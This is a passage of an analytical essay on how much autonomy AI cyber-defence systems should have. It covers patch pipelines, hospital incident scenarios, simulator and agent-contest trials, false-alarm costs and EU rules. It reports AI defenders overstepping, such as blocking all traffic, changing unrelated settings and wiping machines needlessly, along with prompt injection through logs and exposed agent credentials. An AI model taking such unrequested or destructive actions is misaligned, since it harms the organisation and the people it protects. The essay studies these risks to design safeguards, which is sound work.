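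A vendor could organize its repairs in the same way. Each proposed change to the code would start a search for flaws in that change, and each confirmed flaw would start a repair job with its own budget. Every repair job would end with a patch or a report of failure. The pipeline would run permanently, but no single AI system would need to run that long. A database could store earlier flaws and rejected patches for later jobs to consult.

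The vendor's staff would choose which programs the pipeline covers. An AI system could set sub-goals within a job, such as finding every other place where programmers made the same mistake. Without approval, it could edit and test a copy of the code as often as its budget allowed, but it could not release anything.

Approving fixes would be the slow part. A vendor that had to review as many fixes as Mozilla made in that month would have about 20 to check every working day. One way to reduce this work is Team Atlanta's method, in which several agents write patches for the same flaw and another model chooses among them. The chosen patch was usually better than those of any single agent, and three candidates were enough. The vendor could then save its most experienced reviewers for complicated repairs like those in the 1Password study.

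Installing updates needs even less judgement from AI. Ordinary software can install an update on a few machines, check that they still work, and then either install it on the rest or restore the old version. The customer sets the rules for this process once and can allow a shorter wait for urgent fixes.

A pipeline that could release updates on its own would be a very attractive target, since an intruder who took it over could send malicious code to every customer. The AI should therefore have no access to the key that signs the vendor's releases. A person who has read the patch should have to sign each release.

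## How much autonomy response requires

A vendor can wait for someone to read a patch before releasing it, but a hospital with an intruder on its network may have to act before anyone can review the response. A fixed rule can act within a second, so the need for speed alone doesn't determine how much autonomy a defender should have. That also depends on how often attacks take a form nobody planned for and how much harm the defender's own mistakes cause.

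### Three designs on the same night

At 11:20 on Friday night, the intruders use the hospital's maintenance password from an unfamiliar machine, and an hour later they are in the equipment supplier's account.

With fixed rules, the staff have approved the response months in advance. Software matches the use of the password to a rule and disconnects the file-transfer server within about a second. No rule covers the supplier, so at 12:20 the software does nothing. Such rules are already widely used. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that companies let them isolate or rebuild machines without human involvement.

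A bounded service could instead propose actions for a person to approve. Each alarm would start an AI that reads the records and might, within a few minutes, connect the supplier's account with the earlier break-in. It would then phone the technician on call, who has to wake up, understand the proposal and decide. If that takes half an hour, the intruders have that much longer to act. The technician may also miss the call or, after 40 false alarms that month, approve whatever the AI suggests.

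A standing agent would suspend the supplier's account itself and keep looking for the intruders. But if the supplier also uses that account to monitor the hospital's ventilators, and the agent lacks that information, the suspension would stop the monitoring without anyone at the hospital knowing.

| | Fixed rules | Proposals for approval | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a second | A few minutes, plus the time a person takes to decide | Seconds to minutes |
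| Attacks handled | Those that show a listed warning sign | Those the AI recognizes and can explain to a person in time | Those the AI recognizes, even if the intruders keep changing their methods |
| Typical failure | It misses whatever nobody listed | The person is slow, absent or too trusting | It takes a harmful action that nobody foresaw |

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that attacking agents were more autonomous than defending agents, which often needed a person's approval. The survey grades systems by the authority their designers give them, and points out that the same model could run both an assistant that only helps a person and an agent that acts alone. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI is worse at defence. It may reflect the greater harm that a defender's mistakes can do.

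### AI that writes rules for ordinary code to enforce

Fixed rules would handle more attacks if people could write them faster. In November 2026, the security company Impart launched a product that uses AI to write them. Help Net Security's *Impart uses AI to build virtual patches* gives the company's own description. When somebody discloses a new flaw, AI agents write a virtual patch, a rule that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw without changing the faulty program. The agents test the rule on the customer's traffic, and an engineer approves it. Ordinary code then enforces the rule, so the same request always gets the same decision. The customer can withdraw the rule within seconds.

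Impart says customers can have a tested rule as soon as 60 minutes after a flaw is disclosed. In the example it gives, a serious flaw in the web software Node.js, customers had a rule within 24 hours. The first attackers to use the PHP2Shell flaws did so 19 minutes after disclosure, so even a rule that took 60 minutes would have been too late to stop them. But 60 minutes is much faster than waiting weeks for a corrected program, and no AI has to make decisions during an attack.

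This approach suits disclosed flaws. It can't produce a rule for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and a filter on web requests does little to stop an intruder with a valid password.

### Tests in simulators

The CAGE challenges, which take place in a simulated network, are the most widely used tests of defensive agents that choose their own actions. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third involved a group of drones. In the fourth, several agents defend a larger company network together. Most entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many simulated attacks which actions lose the fewest points.

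*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one winning defender lost an average of 8.09 points against one scripted attacker and 4.58 against another, over 1,000 attacks of 100 steps each. The defender would have lost 10 points for every step without control of the most important server, so it can't have lost control often or for long.

However, these attackers were predictable. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winner of the first challenge trained one program against each of the two active attackers and a third to choose between those two programs. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) points out that the simulator had too few kinds of attack for defenders to learn to handle a wider range.

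Rice and colleagues modified a scripted attacker to concentrate on causing damage, then tested two leading defenders from the fourth challenge, KEEP and H-MARL, against it. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before. Part of the increase is because the new attacker does more harm with each machine it controls, so poor adaptation by the defenders doesn't explain all of it.

KEEP also wiped and rebuilt many machines unnecessarily. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6% of its rebuilds were correct, compared with 65.2% for a rule the researchers wrote by hand. As long as the rule waited for each agent to finish its previous action, the tests did not show which of the two scored better overall. The simulator deducts one point for a rebuild, but in a hospital a rebuild could erase everything the staff had saved on that machine since the last backup.

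For the audit, the researchers also had a simple program act as the human supervisor and order the agents to rebuild particular machines. The simulator discarded any order sent to a busy agent, without warning. Only 60.5% of the orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL took effect, compared with about 99% when the supervisor waited until the agent was free. A technician supervising a real defender would need to see whether each order had worked. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning in use on a live network.

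### Contests between AI teams

Defenders that run on language models have also faced live opponents. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 15-minute matches, each between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable computer and another attacking the opposing team's identical computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The lead authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

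In 25 of the 46 team results (54.3%), the defending agent repaired at least one flaw, and in 13 (28.3%) the attacking agent broke in. The difference is statistically significant, but it may overstate the advantage of defence, because a computer with one repaired flaw may still have others, and a repair that stops the computer from working is a failure.

| What counts as success | Teams that achieved it |
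|---|---|
| Attacker breaks in | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 of 46 (54.3%) |
| Defender also keeps every service running | 11 of 46 (23.9%) |
| Defender also has no intruder at any point | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |

Under either of the two stricter measures of defence, the defenders' rate does not differ significantly from the attackers', but with only 46 results, that is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. Much of the defenders' apparent lead came from counting repairs even when services were broken. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and people had to redirect some of the agents. The two tasks were also unequal, because the defenders started with the administrator's password to their machine and the attackers started with only a network address.

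*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) later turns the 54.3% figure into a stronger claim, that the agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities. But the contests measured how many teams patched at least one vulnerability, and nobody knew how many vulnerabilities each machine had.

### Trials on larger networks

In a later study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, defenders had more time and larger networks. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on several practice networks, first without a defender and then against one. Some of them work at Alias Robotics and others at CYBER RANGES, which sells practice networks, so both companies benefit from the conclusion that such trials are useful and AI defenders work.

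In one study of a 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when there was no defender and none when defending agents controlled every machine. The second result counts as complete success under the study's measure, but the agents had blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers, which unplugging the network would also have achieved.

Results were mixed on two more realistic networks. On both networks, the defender knew the layout, had the administrator passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker. One network represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker had taken over both when they were undefended, but it captured nothing against a defender using Claude Opus 4.6. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later.

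On the other network, which represented a technology company, the attacker won, but the defender slowed it from four hours to 12 and limited it to six machines instead of 11. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left a factory password on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the defender's commands, and the attacker found a new administrator password in them.

A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the company network after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus. But it then failed to change any staff passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 machines, as many as it had with no defender. The study's headline claim that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55% excludes this result.

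The study reports only one run for each combination of defender and realistic network. The attacking agent was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so a more careful intruder would probably have been harder to detect.

Mayoral-Vilches also tested a commercial defence system on two robots. The attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The system combined an AI agent with a firewall and other conventional protection, so the trials don't show how much the agent added. He argues from these results that security has to become continuous and "agent-operated", though he accepts that people still supervise today's defenders.

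### Why mild actions can be automatic sooner

False alarms limit what software should do without approval. Suppose that ten of the million events the hospital's computers record each day are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector is right about 99.9% of events, but fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Software that acts on every alarm will therefore nearly always be acting on a false one. This is still worthwhile if:

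real alarms × saving from each > false alarms × cost of each

Suppose that acting at once on a real alarm saves an average of $1,000. The figure is low because most malicious events would have caused no harm. Acting on the real alarms then saves $9,500 a day, so automatic action pays for itself only if each false alarm costs less than $9.50.

The hospital could also wait for a second warning sign before it acts. If 80% of real alarms and 1% of false ones show the second sign, 7.6 real alarms and 10 false ones remain each day.

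| Automatic action | Cost of one false alarm | Daily result if it follows every alarm | Daily result if it needs a second sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the user sign in again | $1 | $8,500 gain | $7,590 gain |
| Disconnect an office computer | $40 | $30,500 loss | $7,200 gain |
| Disconnect a server the emergency department needs | $5,000 | $4,990,500 loss | $42,400 loss |

The hospital should ask users to sign in again after every alarm, because waiting for a second sign of an attack would miss some real ones and avoid very little disruption. It should disconnect an office computer only after a second sign. In this example, a person should decide whether to disconnect the server.

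A second sign helps this much only if innocent activity rarely triggers both. A technician working late on a new laptop would set off one alarm for the hour and another for the machine. The table also assumes that all three actions stop an intruder equally well, but requiring a new sign-in won't stop someone who has stolen the password.

False alarms do less harm when the hospital can easily undo the action. Software can suspend an account for 30 minutes and then restore it automatically unless a person extends the suspension, which limits the harm even if everyone is asleep. Wiping a computer can't be automatically reversed in this way. An action that affects one account is also safer than one that affects a whole department, because it disrupts fewer people. The hospital can therefore automate short, narrow actions early and allow stronger ones as its detectors improve.

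### When the defender causes the damage

A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. AI did not cause the failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many computers could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

An AI defender with the same access could make one bad decision and apply it to every machine at once. The agents that cut off all 30 machines in the practice network did this on a small scale. The hospital could limit how many machines a defender may disconnect in an hour, but a low limit would also make it harder to contain an intruder who was spreading quickly.

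An agent is harder to test than a fixed rule. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explains that an agent may take different actions in identical situations. A defender that passes one drill could therefore act quite differently in the next. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against the standard attacker, chance in KEEP's own choices, and the events that followed from them, accounted for about 89% of the variation in its results.

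Intruders can also use an automated defence to harm the organisation it protects. If software disconnects any server that seems to be guessing passwords, an intruder can close a hospital by making its servers appear to do so. This works against software that follows fixed rules as well as against AI, but AI has a further weakness because intruders can hide instructions in the records it reads.

Broad permissions make all of this worse. In one trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and the defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords for every machine the defender was protecting. The researchers then put the agents on separate computers, but a defender that holds every password is still the most valuable target on the network.

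A safer arrangement is to give the AI no passwords. It would send requests to a small conventional program, which holds the passwords and accepts only a few commands, such as suspending one account for 30 minutes. The program would refuse any request to suspend an account on a list of those that patients' care depends on. An intruder who took over the AI could then suspend some accounts, which would be a nuisance, but could not use the AI to read patient records or create new administrator accounts.

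### When approved actions are not enough

The hospital can usually respond to an unfamiliar attack with standard measures. However intruders get in, they have to use machines, accounts and network connections, which the hospital can disconnect, suspend or block. In the trial with the healthcare provider, the defending agent contained the attack by blocking an address, which is an easy action to approve in advance. The agent took 48 minutes, and a technician on call might have been as quick.

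Fixed rules fail against new attacks mainly because nobody can list every warning sign. The hospital can avoid this problem by letting a time-limited AI investigator decide when to use approved actions, such as suspending for 30 minutes any supplier's account that patient care doesn't depend on. At 12:20 on Friday night, the investigator could suspend the equipment supplier's account about as fast as a standing agent could, even though nobody had predicted that the intruders would use that account. If the account monitored the ventilators, the investigator would have to call a person. People would still set the limits, and the AI could act within them at the speed that Drexler wanted for tactics.

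In a long attack, even an agent that runs continuously needs written notes. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacking agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* began to run out of working memory and lost passwords and other findings, so the researchers had them save notes in files. A series of shorter investigations could use the same kind of notes.

More authority doesn't always help either. The defender that lost on the company network had administrator access to every machine. It lost because it overlooked a factory password, which a routine check could have found before the attack. None of these trials compared a standing agent with an investigator limited to approved actions, and that comparison would be the best test of whether the extra freedom is worth having.

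Approved actions fail when only drastic measures would work. Suppose the intruders control the machine that manages the hospital's staff accounts. Suspending one account is useless because they can create another, and shutting the machine down could lock out the whole night shift. A standing agent could shut it down at once, but a false alarm does the most harm when the response is this drastic.

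The hospital's managers can make some of these decisions in advance too. They could allow software to shut down the account machine if two separate monitoring systems report an intruder on it and nobody on call answers within five minutes. Staff would then have to work on paper until morning, which they would need to practise beforehand. Letting an agent decide alone would make sense if intruders could do serious harm within those five minutes and nothing milder would slow them down. Even then, the hospital would have to believe that the agent was less likely to shut the machine down by mistake than the intruders were to attack it.

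## How the answer changes with the system defended

The hospital may need software that can shut down its account machine at night, but the controller for its hot water may need no responder at all. Five conditions make it more likely that preventive hardening is enough:

- The system's function is small and stable, so engineers have less code to get right and attackers gain no openings from new features.
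- Someone can write a specification. Proofs and firewall rules both depend on knowing in advance what the system should do.
- The owner controls updates, so a fix reaches every copy.
- Few people and accounts have access, which leaves fewer passwords to steal and fewer staff to deceive.
- Damage is slow or reversible, so a person can correct whatever the hardening missed.

The speed of damage matters most for autonomy. If harm takes days, people have time to make up for failures in the other four.

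### A single-purpose controller

The hot-water controller meets all five conditions. It reads two temperatures and moves a valve. Its specification could fit on a page: keep the tank hot enough to kill dangerous bacteria, never send scalding water to the taps, and accept no messages except signed updates. One maintenance company has access, and if the controller fails, the water cools over several hours.

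Engineers could write this program in Rust and prove that it meets its specification, which would remove almost every software attack. Even a correct program would overheat the water if someone tampered with a thermometer to make it read 20 degrees too low. A mechanical valve that mixes in cold water prevents scalding whatever the program does. Beyond that, the hospital needs only an ordinary temperature alarm and an engineer who can come the next morning.

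Even a system with a small function needs a fast response if a failure can do damage quickly. The flight computer on DARPA's helicopter had a fairly narrow job, but a failure could have killed the pilots in seconds. The engineers therefore built the response into the design, so that a crashed camera partition restarted at once without anyone having to decide.

### A widely used open-source library

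A compression library such as zlib does a job that rarely changes, and much of that job is easy to specify. Its maintainers decide when to release a new version, but they don't control the thousands of products that contain old ones. A flaw can therefore put many organizations in danger at once.

Safe code and proofs can remove most of the library's own flaws, but old copies remain, and users must still trust the maintainers. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in a release of XZ Utils, another compression library, after spending over two years earning its maintainer's trust. Rewriting XZ Utils in Rust would not have prevented this. Having few trusted people helps only if none of them can act alone, so a second maintainer should approve each release. Outsiders should also be able to build the program from the published code and confirm that the result matches the released file.

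Once someone reports a flaw in the library, its maintainers need to fix it within hours or days. Bounded repair jobs are enough for this, as long as a person signs the release. The library has no network of its own to defend, so the organizations that run it have to respond to intruders.

### A large company's network

In March 2026, Handala, a group sponsored by Iran, wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*, the group had gained access to an administrator's account for Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing a company's computers and phones. Erasing a lost phone is a normal use of Intune, so the same commands would have worked even if the software had no flaws.

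A company like this meets none of the five conditions. It changes its software all the time, depends on dozens of suppliers for updates and has thousands of accounts. Nobody can list everything an honest employee might need to do, and an intruder can cause lasting damage in minutes.

Better rules could still limit the damage. Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), compares hospitals with banks. Banks limit the size of transactions and make customers wait before a higher limit takes effect. A company could likewise limit administrators to wiping 20 devices an hour and delay any increase until the next day. An intruder with eight hours of access could then wipe at most 160 devices instead of tens of thousands.

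The company would still have to watch for stolen accounts that stay within the limits and for trusted programs that turn harmful, and a person or a program would have to respond within minutes. Fixed rules and a time-limited AI investigator that can take only approved actions would probably be enough for most attacks. The case for a standing defender is stronger here than for the other systems because the network and the attacks keep changing, but no trial has yet shown that such a company needs one.

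### Devices whose software cannot be replaced

An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, does a narrow job that rarely changes, and the hospital can specify which messages it should send and receive. But the hospital can't change the pump's software, and a wrong dose can do permanent harm within minutes.

Many hospitals have such devices. In March 2026 the security company RunSafe surveyed 551 people involved in buying medical devices in the United States, Britain and Germany. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 28% said their organizations used devices the maker no longer supported, and 44% said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* applies the 44% only to unsupported devices, which can't be right if only 28% use any. About a quarter reported an attack that had affected medical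 devices in the past year. RunSafe sells protection for such devices, so it benefits from these results.

A study of actual devices also suggests that their software is old. The security company Forescout checked whether the secure remote access software on more than 2.5 million devices, across over 50 healthcare networks, could support encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Only fairly recent versions can. According to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026), 50% of ordinary IT devices had such software, compared with 16% of industrial devices, such as building controls, and 6% of medical devices. This measures age only indirectly, because some devices may leave out the feature for other reasons, but the gap is large.

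A patch for a device may have to wait for the vendor's next release, for recertification or for new hardware. The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* adds that some owners can tolerate continued attacks more easily in the short term than stopping a machine to patch it. Sometimes nobody is left to write the patch. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine gives the examples of a water utility with a controller certified in 2011 and a hospital with a pump whose maker has changed hands twice.

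The hospital therefore has to put its protection around the device. A small gateway could let the pump send dose records to one server and receive drug settings from another, and block everything else. This would keep most attackers from reaching the pump's flaws without changing the pump.

The Infosecurity article also recommends altering the compiled program so that its layout in memory differs from the one an exploit was written for. The flaw remains, but the exploit usually fails. The article says this requires neither the source code nor recertification. A hospital should still ask the maker first because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, anyone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer under new European liability rules. Whether this kind of change is substantial may depend on the device.

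Attackers can still use the connections the gateway allows, and hospital staff often have broad access for good reasons. Preuveneers says ward computers stay logged in for a whole shift. Many hospitals also have "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record in an emergency and have the access checked later. He warns that people work around controls that get in their way, so a stricter rule may only lead nurses to share a password.

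An intruder near these devices can do harm within minutes. Software can safely disconnect a pump by a fixed rule if the pump keeps delivering the dose set at the bedside without a network connection. If disconnection would interrupt treatment, a nurse has to decide whether to disconnect it. Similarly, a factory could let software cut the link between its offices and its machinery, while an operator decides whether to stop a chemical process that is dangerous to halt suddenly.

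| System | Conditions it meets | What hardening removes | What remains | How fast someone must act | Least autonomy that would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose controller | All five | Almost all software attacks | False readings, faulty hardware, errors in the specification | Hours to days | None beyond an ordinary alarm |
| Open-source library | Small function, partial specification, few trusted people | Most flaws in its own code | Old copies, dishonest or deceived maintainers | Hours to days for a fix | Bounded repair jobs, with a person signing releases |
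| Large company's network | None | Many software flaws and excess permissions | Stolen accounts, deceived staff, harmful updates | Minutes | Fixed rules and a time-limited investigator with approved actions |
| Devices that cannot be patched | Small function, specifiable network traffic | Most routes to the device | The device's own flaws, permitted connections, shared logins | Minutes | Fixed rules around the device, with a person deciding anything that affects treatment or production |

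### How long the transition could take

Much of today's software is still unsafe, though nobody has counted how much. Very rough estimates put the core of a modern Linux system at over 250 million lines of code, including about 40 million in its kernel, and all the world's software at between hundreds of billions and trillions of lines. The share written in C or C++ is unknown.

Translating 250 million lines would cost between $5 million and $78 million at the prices of the libgit2 and Bun translations, which ranged from 2 to 31 cents per line. A team working at Bun's pace of nearly 50,000 lines a day would need about 14 years, so 14 teams could finish in a year. These figures leave out most of the checking. Translating 500 billion lines at the same pace would take 10,000 teams almost three years. The Great Refactor aims to translate only 100 million lines by 2030.

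Proofs are much more expensive. By a rough estimate, seL4 cost $350 to $400 per line of code. At that rate, 250 million lines would cost around $100 billion. AI should lower the cost considerably, but proofs tend to get harder as programs grow.

In *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, Chlipala expects that within a few years, regularly rewriting a large program will cost no more than a software subscription does today. He recalls that when he started graduate school, everyone seemed to agree that serious programming tools had to work with programs for x86 processors, the standard kind in desktop computers. Within a few years, developers had built largely separate software for mobile phones and the web, without AI. This shows that people can build new software quickly, but it is weaker evidence that old software disappears, because phones spread alongside desktop computers and hospitals now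 have to protect both.

The opposite view is that new insecure code will arrive faster than old code goes out of use. In October 2025 GitHub, which stores a large share of the world's code, began planning for ten times its existing capacity, and by February 2026 it thought it would need 30 times. GitHub also runs automatic tests, so its capacity doesn't directly measure lines of code, but AI is clearly adding a lot to GitHub's workload. Programmers who hurry to release AI-written code may leave in basic mistakes, such as a database password that anyone visiting a website can read.

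Each year, the amount of memory-unsafe code changes by:

new code × unsafe share − unsafe code retired

Suppose a company writes 2 million lines of code a year, 40% of them in unsafe languages, and retires 1 million lines of old unsafe code a year. Its unsafe code shrinks by 200,000 lines a year. If AI triples the amount of new code and nothing else changes, the company's unsafe code grows by 1.4 million lines a year. But if the company writes all new code in memory-safe languages, as Google largely does for Android, its unsafe code shrinks by 1 million lines a year, however much code AI writes.

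Both views can therefore be partly right. Memory errors could become rarer even as the amount of code grows, because a company can choose a memory-safe language for all its new code. No choice of language eliminates the password mistake, and flaws like it could increase as the amount of code grows.

Replacing code also helps only when the old copies stop running. Suppose every new medical device is secure from the start of 2028, and the hospital replaces one-fifteenth of its devices each year. Even with faster translation, half of its old devices would still be in use in mid-2035, and the hospital would retire the last of them around the start of 2043.

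### Who pays for safer software

The maker usually pays to harden a product, while the customer suffers most of the loss if an attack succeeds. IBM puts the average cost of a healthcare breach in 2026 at $6.64 million (Diaz, 2026, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*).

Suppose a company could spend $5 million to make its pump more secure. 1,000 hospitals use the pump, and the change would reduce each hospital's yearly chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points. The hospitals would save $6,640 each per year, or $6.64 million in total, but the company would save nothing. It could recover its costs by charging each hospital $5,000 more. But a hospital can't easily tell whether the pump is safer, and a competitor could make the same promise without doing the work.

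Buyers have begun to put some pressure on makers. In RunSafe's survey, 56% said they had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% a year earlier, and about three-quarters said they would pay more for better protection. In the United States, makers of new connected devices must also supply a list of each device's software components, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity*. The list lets a hospital check for known flaws before it buys a device, but does little for devices it already has.

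Charities could cover some of the remaining cost. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests paying verification experts to work inside companies and city governments. It gives priority to products whose makers have little reason to improve them, such as industrial control software and the programs that small banks and hospitals use.

### New duties on makers in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, makes manufacturers responsible for more of the work of securing their products. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that manufacturers will have to design products securely and handle their flaws for at least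 five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. When negotiators agreed on the text, the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* described security updates as being installed automatically. If the hospital had accepted automatic updates for its file-transfer program, it might not have gone nine days without the patch.

One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report any flaw that attackers are using. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and 14 days after a fix is available for a final report. Makers must also inform affected users, and the authorities may do so if a maker fails to. Under the European Union's enacted text, reporting a flaw does not in itself increase the maker's liability, which should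 reduce the temptation to keep quiet. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

The act does least for the systems that are hardest to protect. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. Its reporting duty covers products sold before 11 December 2027, but its main duties apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them. A maker might therefore put off rewriting an old program to avoid those duties. The act also excludes free software that nobody earns money from, and it places lighter duties on organizations that support open-source projects for commercial use. But a company has to check the security of any library it includes in its product, which gives it a reason to help the library's maintainers.

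Makers are still waiting for some of the details. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* says the standard came out on 18 November 2026, 13 months before the main duties begin in December 2027. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that without suitable standards, the makers of some important products will have to pay for an outside assessment instead of doing their own. In a statement in the Bundestag lobby register, German industry has asked for a postponement, but the deadline had not changed as of late November 2026.

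New liability rules cover some of what the act leaves out. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives member countries until 9 December 2026 to make software makers strictly liable for defective products. A security flaw can count as a defect, and Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) says makers cannot escape liability for a missing security update that was within their control. These rules do apply to medical devices, but products sold before that date stay under the old rules. The directive compensates people rather than organizations, so an injured patient could claim, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under it.

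Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Cyber Resilience Act will be out of date before it fully applies, because it mainly requires makers to show that a product is secure when it goes on sale. He cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Like the Zero Day Clock's figures, these probably exaggerate the fall. But he is right that a check at the time of sale reveals little about how secure the product will be in its fifth year.

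He proposes having AI agents defend products and check them continuously, which is the kind of defence his company sells. Regular AI checks make sense for a robot with a lot of unproved software, and its maker could run them as separate jobs during the years of support that the act already requires. They would add much less to the hot-water controller, because a correct proof still holds when attackers get faster, although those attackers can find the controller's remaining flaws sooner.
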